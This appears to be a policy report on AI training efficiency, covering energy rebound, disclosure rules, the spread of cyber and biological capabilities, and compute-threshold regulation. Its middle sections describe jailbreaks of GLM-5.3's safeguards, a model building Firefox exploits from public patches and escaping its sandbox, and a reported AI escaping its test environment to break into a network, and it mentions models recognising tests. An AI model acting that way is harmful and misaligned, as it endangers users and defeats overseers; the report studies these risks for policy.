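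The best evidence for real savings comes from the years before the AI boom. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures in which data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20 to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73%. Some of the extra work would not have happened at the old cost, so the true saving was smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, efficiency kept the growth in energy use modest.

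In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field used efficient models, specialised chips and well-run data centres in places with clean electricity. The forecast can't be checked yet, because 2030 hasn't arrived and no public statistic measures emissions from training separately. The IEA, however, expects emissions from data centres of all kinds to double, to about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

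Company data also show energy per task falling while total use rises. Google reported that the energy used for a typical Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. But the combined electricity use of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta grew by 20% in 2024, to 110 TWh. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses.

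Using models for more demanding tasks can also cancel out energy savings. The IEA estimates that a simple text answer from a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 Wh of chip electricity, while an agent that reasons through several steps with the same model uses about 50 Wh. This thousandfold increase would offset three years of tenfold annual gains in energy efficiency.

The IEA's High Efficiency Case shows lower electricity use than its central projection, but it assumes that demand for AI follows the same path in both. In effect, it assumes that the extra efficiency causes no rebound in demand, so it can't be used as evidence that the rebound is small.

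Efficiency research has greatly reduced the energy needed for a model of a given ability, but there is no sign that it has reduced total energy use. While chips and grid connections remain scarce, it probably has little effect on the total. Over the next several years, it seems more likely to raise electricity use than to lower it, because leading developers have kept finding reasons to train larger models. If the markets for AI become saturated, as the market for computers did after 2000, the savings sought in "Green AI" could still appear.

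### Disclosure rules and efficiency labels

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to document energy use. Its AI Act (2024) makes developers of general-purpose models record each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and lets them estimate it from training compute if they haven't measured it. They have to show the record to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they count as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of that compute, so better algorithms can make a capable open model exempt from the requirement.

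These records would show whether each new model takes less energy to train than the last. They wouldn't show whether a company had used the saving to train other models that it never released, or how much electricity its customers use when they run its models.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report each site's energy use every year, along with measures such as power usage effectiveness (PUE). The totals would show growth in electricity use, which is needed to measure rebound. But the reports don't separate training from other computing or record how much useful work the electricity produced, so a regulator can't tell whether a site used more electricity because training became cheaper or because an unrelated service gained customers.

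A more efficient algorithm can worsen a site's PUE (its total energy use divided by the energy used for computing) while reducing its energy use. If a site uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 20 for cooling and other overhead, its PUE is 1.2. If a new algorithm halves the computing to 50 units but the overhead falls only to 15, the PUE rises to 1.3, although the site now uses 65 units instead of 120. If the site then fills the spare capacity with new work, its PUE returns to 1.2.

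Energy labels also omit total energy use. The AI Energy Score, a public ranking that the IEA uses as a source, compares how much energy open-weight models use for the same tasks under standard conditions. It can help a customer choose a smaller model for a simple job. But it doesn't measure how many tasks a model performs, and a cheaper, well-rated model may attract more of them. To measure rebound, researchers would need companies to publish yearly electricity totals for training, research and use, together with the amount of work done in each. Researchers would still have to estimate how much of that work would have happened without the efficiency gain.

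Limits on total power restrain rebound because they hold no matter how cheap each task becomes. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW of grid connections for data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and is now inviting applications for 200 MW of additional capacity. But a local limit can push projects elsewhere, and training is especially easy to move because no customer is waiting for an immediate answer.

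## How wider access raises danger, and whether defences can keep up

Cheaper training has let more companies build capable models, and several of them publish the weights. Pilz and colleagues expected dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way as useful ones, and cybersecurity now provides a test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with much the same ability.

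### The argument and its premises

The argument that cheaper training is dangerous has five steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A leading developer's model is the first to show a dangerous capability | The capability takes a lot of compute, and the developer notices it |
| Reproducing the capability gets cheaper | The savings apply to this capability, and other developers learn the methods |
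| More actors obtain it | The cost of training was what had stopped them |
| Some of these actors are malicious or careless | Newcomers are no more careful than the first developers, and nothing deters them |
| They cause serious harm | The capability removes a hard step in an attack, and defences have not improved in time |

Pilz and colleagues allow for two exceptions to the first step. Small biological models may need little compute, and a developer's tests can miss a capability that users discover after release, in which case nobody gets a warning. Mythos Preview followed the expected pattern, since Anthropic found the ability before release and gave access only to selected defenders.

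There is good evidence that the number of capable developers grows as costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, four years after OpenAI trained it.

A larger number of actors raises the danger even if newcomers are as careful as the leaders. Suppose that each actor has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that these probabilities are independent. With n actors, the probability of at least one disaster is

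1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the formula gives 3% for three actors, 26% for thirty and 95% for three hundred. The 1% is arbitrary, and real actors aren't independent, because the same laws and the same fear of retaliation restrain many of them. The formula also leaves out how the number of actors affects their ability to coordinate. A few developers could agree to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that a pause would work once many actors could build one.

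Carelessness can be enough to cause harm. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

### What small models can already do

Many harmful uses need only a small model. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face, averaged them for each model, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. Puri defined this at each date as the size that a quarter of the models that reached that average fell below. For an average of 35% (the best model scored 52%), that size shrank about tenfold in a year.

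Puri then estimated how much computing an attacker would need for campaigns of disinformation, voice cloning, deepfakes and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim). Each estimate started from a real case, such as the 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts in a campaign around the Brexit referendum. Puri divided the campaigns into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing needed for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri ran simulations with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes to produce a range for each campaign.

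Much of each range was within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the upper estimates. As a rough plausibility check, 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each contain 5 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 3 × 10^17 operations to write them, which takes about eight hours on a chip that performs 10^13 operations a second.

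The study shows that such campaigns are cheap to run, but not that cheaper training made them possible. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer uses ten times as much text. Many small models also learned from larger ones that somebody had to train first. The Brexit campaign took place before modern language models existed, so the people behind it managed without them. AI mainly reduces the labour such campaigns need.

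Puri also had to assume that small models are good enough for the job. Some experiments support this. In one that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people recognised artificial faces only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Evidence from real crimes is weaker, because investigators rarely disclose which model the criminals used.

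### Evidence from cybersecurity and biology

GLM-5.3 is the best test of the later steps in the argument. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an outside experiment confirms that the model can carry out serious attacks.

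*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's source code before it ships them, and describes security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid alerting attackers. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public information available up to the release date, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped.

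Working alone, the model then identified which changes repaired security flaws, chose flaws it could combine, and wrote an exploit, a program that takes advantage of them. The resulting web page could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as it loaded. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), this method worked against all six versions of Firefox current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

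A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop. Each time, the model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed.

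Attackers have used AI in real break-ins. Booz Allen Hamilton lists a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. In August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country. Booz Allen Hamilton sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but Anthropic, which reported the first case, is an AI developer.

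The consequences so far have been serious but less severe than the worst predictions. Some commentators warned in April that Mythos Preview would be disastrous in criminals' hands. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights. Lambert made that argument shortly before "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which was followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert still expects turbulence rather than disaster, though with less confidence, and concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

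Lambert points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. A rise in reported flaws doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because defenders report many of them in order to fix them. But Lambert was writing only two or three months after GLM-5.3 came out, and criminals may need longer to build new tools into their operations.

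In biology, the evidence comes mostly from tests and forecasts. Developers run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing.

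*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, stresses that to build a weapon, an attacker with such help would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text. The premise that a model removes the last hard step is therefore better supported in cybersecurity, where a working exploit is a finished tool, than in biology. The worry about biology rests more on how many people a successful attack could kill.

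### Open weights, theft and paid access

None of the attackers in these cases needed to train a frontier model. The strongest objection to the whole argument is therefore that training costs seldom keep people from getting the capabilities they want, because they can pay to use a model, download one or steal one.

Paid access leaves the developer with the most control. It can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Puri notes that OpenAI closed several accounts involved in cyberattacks. Determined users can still get past many safeguards with carefully worded prompts. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control permanently, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Bernardi and colleagues add that a small team with the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

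Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them if the thief shares them. Pilz and colleagues consider rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups capable of attempting such a theft. Weights can also leak without a break-in. Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week somebody had put the weights online.

These routes are much faster than waiting for training to get cheaper. In the earlier example of a capability that costs $100 million to train, a group with $100,000 would wait three years if the cost fell tenfold a year, and a group with $1 million would wait two. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The falling cost of training in the second and third years makes no difference to an attacker who is content to download a model.

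### Who would have to train their own model

Cheaper training raises the danger mainly by increasing the number of companies that can release a dangerous open-weight model. The objection is right about most attackers, but it overlooks the companies whose models they could use. Z.ai, for example, could afford to build GLM-5.3 only because training had become cheaper. If five of six open-weight developers held back a dangerous model and the sixth published one, attackers would have it.

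Some other actors would need to train a model themselves. A government agency may want a model that no foreign company can inspect or withdraw. It can usually afford to train one already, so cheaper training matters less to it than to poorer groups. Someone who wants an ability that every open-weight developer has deliberately left out, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, may also have to train a model. Bernardi and colleagues say that leaving out an ability is harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests. If open-weight developers widely adopted this safeguard, the cost of training would become a real barrier for would-be bioterrorists.

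Private training would also be harder to notice as it got cheaper. Kembery points out that authorities can now keep track of powerful models because developers train them in large, conspicuous data centres. A capable model that needed only a few chips could not be tracked this way. Kembery cites a 2024 projection that the cost of a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same drop would take three years.

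Well-meaning developers are the last group, and possibly the most important. If a leading company found that it could not reliably control a new model, it might decide not to release it. But Pilz and colleagues warn that cheaper training would let more and more developers build a similar model, until one of them released it. Keeping weights secret would not prevent this, because these developers train their own models.

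### Why a better model helps more in cybersecurity than in biology

How much harm follows depends on the offence–defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their advantage for defence, but whether that works depends on this balance, and there is no general rule. A review of military technologies that they cite found that the balance varied greatly from case to case, with missiles, for example, probably favouring attack.

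In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skills, but once a program's owner fixes a flaw, it is gone from every updated copy. Owners also know their systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to earlier tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defence.

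A leader's advantage also lasts long enough to be useful. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Closed models have improved since then. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never did. Defenders who can test their networks with the newest models should find many weaknesses that GLM-5.3 would miss.

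An attacker with GLM-5.3 could break Firefox for $1,000 but could not break Chrome for $100,000, which suggests that strong defences can help. A better model might still break Chrome, and few organisations have resources like Google's. Schools, hospitals and small government offices often run old software and employ few security staff. Automated defence also needs permission to act inside sensitive networks, and Pilz and colleagues note that this creates its own risks.

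Published fixes can also help attackers. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found most of what it needed in Mozilla's fixes. As defenders use AI to find flaws faster, they publish more fixes, and attackers can use each one to locate a flaw that stays exploitable until users install the update.

Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. Human bodies can't be updated like software, and a better model doesn't speed up most of the work of responding to an outbreak. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the vaccine was first authorised about eleven months later, after clinical trials. Companies then had to make and distribute hundreds of millions of doses. Puri argues that designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues add that even a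 very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

The most promising defences in biology therefore restrict the materials and equipment an attacker needs, rather than relying on defenders having a better model than attackers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks protect people whether an attacker got the knowledge from an AI model or a textbook.

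### Adapting while the capability is still rare

Bernardi and colleagues set out a general framework for such defences. They distinguish between controlling which capabilities developers create and share, and adapting society to the capabilities that spread anyway. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for a warmer world. Unlike adaptation, control also hinders legitimate uses. For example, a model that refuses all questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

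The framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the stage of an attack at which each measure works. Against spear phishing, a company can keep its employees' contact details private to make the attack harder to attempt. It can train employees to recognise fake messages and limit who can open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones to make stolen files less useful. For attacks on power or water supplies, remedies include spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims.

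Toner distinguishes policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policy aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Timing matters because the number of people who can reach a fixed capability keeps growing, whereas rising costs mean that only a few companies need watching at the frontier. Toner compares this to nuclear controls if a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

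Toner therefore rejects the idea of keeping such capabilities out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. The realistic goal is to use the adaptation period, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for a capability before many actors have it. Preparation could include training the operators of power grids, building new frontier abilities into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases. (Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.)

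Developers can lengthen the adaptation period by delaying the release of open models by months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Faster efficiency gains would shorten it. For the group with $1 million in the earlier example, doubling the yearly fall in cost from tenfold to twentyfold would cut the wait from 24 months to about 18, while an open-weight release after six months would cut it to six. Decisions about releasing weights therefore affect the adaptation period more directly than the exact pace of efficiency research does.

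Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on defences and less on delay. They think restrictions can keep capabilities out of general reach for a few months at most, and that governments trying for longer would need increasingly intrusive powers over software and research. Defences spread across society also fail more gradually, whereas in their view a country that relied only on keeping models scarce could lose its protection through a single discovery that made training cheaper. This is a strong argument against relying on scarcity alone, but a weaker one against delay, since a few months can be valuable to defenders who are ready to use them, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept.

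They also admit that adaptation can be painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with safer browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, but only after attackers had done a lot of damage. Toner warns that the adaptation period could be too short to avoid a catastrophe if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made widely available models much better at hacking. Toner is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

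In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They announced STABL, a research organisation to study it. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they want institutions to change instead of merely slowing AI down.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers an economic explanation for the neglect of defences. The benefits of a more robust society are spread over many people, while the costs fall on a few. A hospital that replaces its old computers pays the whole bill, but some of the benefit goes to other organisations that attackers could have reached through its network. Most hospitals will therefore spend less than would be best for everyone. Mengesha proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations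 agree in advance on what each will do and have permanent bodies to coordinate them.

Adaptation is also politically harder than restriction. Adaptation needs new laws, public money and cooperation between many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a weakness of the American government. A president can restrict AI companies with a single order, and the companies bear most of the cost.

### How long the defences take

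Software makers have had some success in using the delay. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This is good evidence that a head start of a few months is useful. But a flaw stays open until somebody writes and tests a repair and users install it, and the number found doesn't show how many were still open when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

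Once a fix is public, the time defenders have shrinks from months to hours. Firefox was released six times during the 40 days of Epoch AI's experiment, about once a week, which is fast for most software. GLM-5.3 needed between half a day and two days to build an attack, so a fix that waited three days for the next release gave an attacker enough time. Mozilla could close this gap by shipping fixes within hours of publishing them, or by keeping them private until they ship. According to the Russian report, Epoch AI also advises developers not to repair several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

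Organisations that take months to install updates face a harder problem, because faster fixes from Mozilla or Google don't protect them until they are installed. Open-weight models trail frontier models by six or seven months on cyber tasks. To finish before open-weight models gained a dangerous capability, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old systems would have to start before frontier models had it, based on a forecast.

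DNA screening has taken even longer. President Biden's executive order on AI included rules for it in October 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan, writing after the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026, still listed better screening among the measures that governments should adopt. That delay is at least two and a half years, whereas open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier in general ability by four to eight months.

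If the gap in biology is similar, open-weight models probably reached the level that OpenAI described in early 2025 before the end of that year. Nobody has measured the gap in biology as carefully as in cybersecurity, and some open-weight developers may have left out the relevant knowledge. The delay in screening had little to do with AI, since the checks don't require a frontier model. A longer adaptation period would help only if governments used it to introduce the checks.

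## Rules built on chips and training compute

Governments can use an adaptation period only if they know it has begun, and ideally they would know before a dangerous model exists. The European Union and several American states have therefore tied legal duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has to test a model, report on it or notify the authorities. Efficiency research makes these thresholds less effective, because each efficiency gain lets a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. The United States also restricts which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips. Better algorithms weaken these restrictions too, but more slowly.

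### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available trigger for regulation. Scaling laws link compute to loss, and models with lower loss have tended to be more capable and more widely used, so compute gives a rough idea of how much harm a model could do. A developer can easily calculate compute before training starts by applying the 6ND rule to the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

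Heim and Koessler also consider the threshold hard to evade. With a given method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, which is usually less dangerous. But better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and Hooker had warned in 2024 that thresholds could soon be obsolete for this reason. Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency improves gradually across the whole field, which gives regulators time to respond.

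In their scheme, the compute threshold is a first filter that picks out models for scrutiny, and tests of each model then determine which safeguards it needs. Compute alone can't settle that, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous. Catching a few harmless models wastes some effort, but missing a dangerous one is worse because nobody then has to test it.

Lawmakers also had to decide which computation counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act instead counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. The EU's choice has held up better because reinforcement learning now produces much of the progress at the frontier. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements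 after pretraining could raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold, requiring developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states then passed their own laws.

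| Law | Compute trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
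| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. In California, the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million, as well as cheaper models distilled from them. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and moved its start to 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

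California's law, SB 53, began as a narrower bill. In July 2025 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added disclosure duties for the largest companies, following the advice of experts convened by Governor Newsom (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. In November 2026 the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

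Both the EU and California planned for their thresholds to go out of date, though neither threshold changes automatically. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legal definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

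### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C / r^t in t years. The table applies this to a model that took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, to train in 2024. The costs use the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and don't account for chips getting cheaper.

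| Yearly fall in compute | Compute for the same capability in 2027 | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | $16 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $600,000 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $75,000 |
| Tenfold | 10^22 FLOP | $16,000 |

With threefold yearly progress, the 2027 model would use 1/27 of the EU's threshold, and with sixfold progress it would use 1/216. The sixfold figure is also below 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

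Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as much compute as the EU AI Act's threshold, while training DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 took roughly half the threshold amount. If these estimates are right, the Act presumes systemic risk for GPT-4 but not for the other three models, which are much more capable.

Better evidence came from Anthropic's own records. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that many took "considerably less", and that a colleague of Kaplan's confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the models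 took.

Models below 10^26 do not meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above that threshold, which it probably has. In a reply to backslashN, another commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that California's threshold misses models near the frontier, though perhaps not the very best ones. Outsiders without records from the company or its chip supplier also overestimated the compute used. This is a problem for regulators because one attraction of compute as a measure was that outsiders could check it.

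backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion. Many proposals for international agreements assume that dangerous models need huge clusters, which inspectors can find. One plan even allowed researchers to publish efficiency methods freely, on the grounds that only monitored clusters could exploit them. backslashN suspects that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous. That seems premature for small clusters. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need about four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed they achieved then. But the margin is smaller than many people had assumed, and it shrinks every year.

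A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Developers' budgets keep growing, and many of the models that pass 10^25 FLOP in the next few years will be unremarkable for their time. Heim and Koessler therefore think it is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but regulators might raise it if experience showed that models of that size were fairly safe, if the rules began to burden small developers, or if society became better at withstanding attacks.

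### Changing the trigger

Lawmakers could keep the compute threshold and adjust it, or they could use a different measure.

| Trigger | Effect of better training algorithms | When regulators can apply it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Erodes it again | Before training | Efficient models below the new line |
| Efficiency-adjusted compute | Little, if the adjustment is right | Before training | Unusually efficient developers |
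| Capability tests | None | After training | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Company's size or spending | Little | At any time | Small companies with strong models |
| Pretraining loss | Little | During training | Gains from reinforcement learning |

Lowering the compute threshold is simple, but a lower threshold would no longer exclude smaller developers, which was one of the reasons for choosing compute. To keep pace with tenfold yearly progress, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 10^22 FLOP by 2027. Training at that scale costs about $16,000, so the law would cover university groups and start-ups that have never trained anything near the frontier, and the regulator would have far more developers to supervise.

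A threshold could instead count effective compute, the actual number of operations multiplied by how much more efficient methods have become since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Estimates of yearly progress run from threefold to sixtyfold. After three years, matching 10^25 FLOP with base-year methods would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the low end and 4.6 × 10^19 at the high end, which is about the size of Karpathy's $73 nanochat run. An average for the whole field would also be inaccurate for individual models, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied by a factor of 41 even within companies. To measure effective compute more accurately, the regulator would have to know each developer's methods, which companies guard closely.

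Capability tests are the most direct measure of what lawmakers care about, and training a dangerous model more efficiently doesn't help it pass them. But they can only be run once the model's weights exist and could be stolen. They can also miss an ability, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested, which Pachocki expects to become more common. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with capability tests, so that regulators catch efficient models as well as large ones. A cheap general benchmark could serve as a second filter, and any model that matched a chosen reference model on it would then get full safety tests.

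Rules could also apply to companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so no plausible efficiency gain would bring it below a sensible spending threshold. A company-wide rule can also cover what happens between training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, a change that counting the operations in a training run would not have revealed.

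But company size is a poor guide to who can spread a dangerous capability. Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3, a model with hacking abilities, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's revenue threshold. A rule aimed at companies that spend heavily suits risks that arise inside the leading companies. Covering the companies that quickly catch up with them would also require a rule based on what their models can do.

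### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared yardstick. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would train up to the next limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

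Pachocki expressed loss as log-perplexity per token. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms, gives the correct next token a probability of about one half on (geometric) average. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

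Such a limit would fix the main weakness of compute thresholds, because it would still apply when a better pretraining method lets a developer reach it with less compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

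Developers would have to agree soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, instead of the 11 months it would have taken at the old rate.

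Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a document equally well, but the first divides it into 30% more tokens, the first will have a loss of 0.54 per token when the second has a loss of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion. Companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI measured its models on part of its own private code.

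According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

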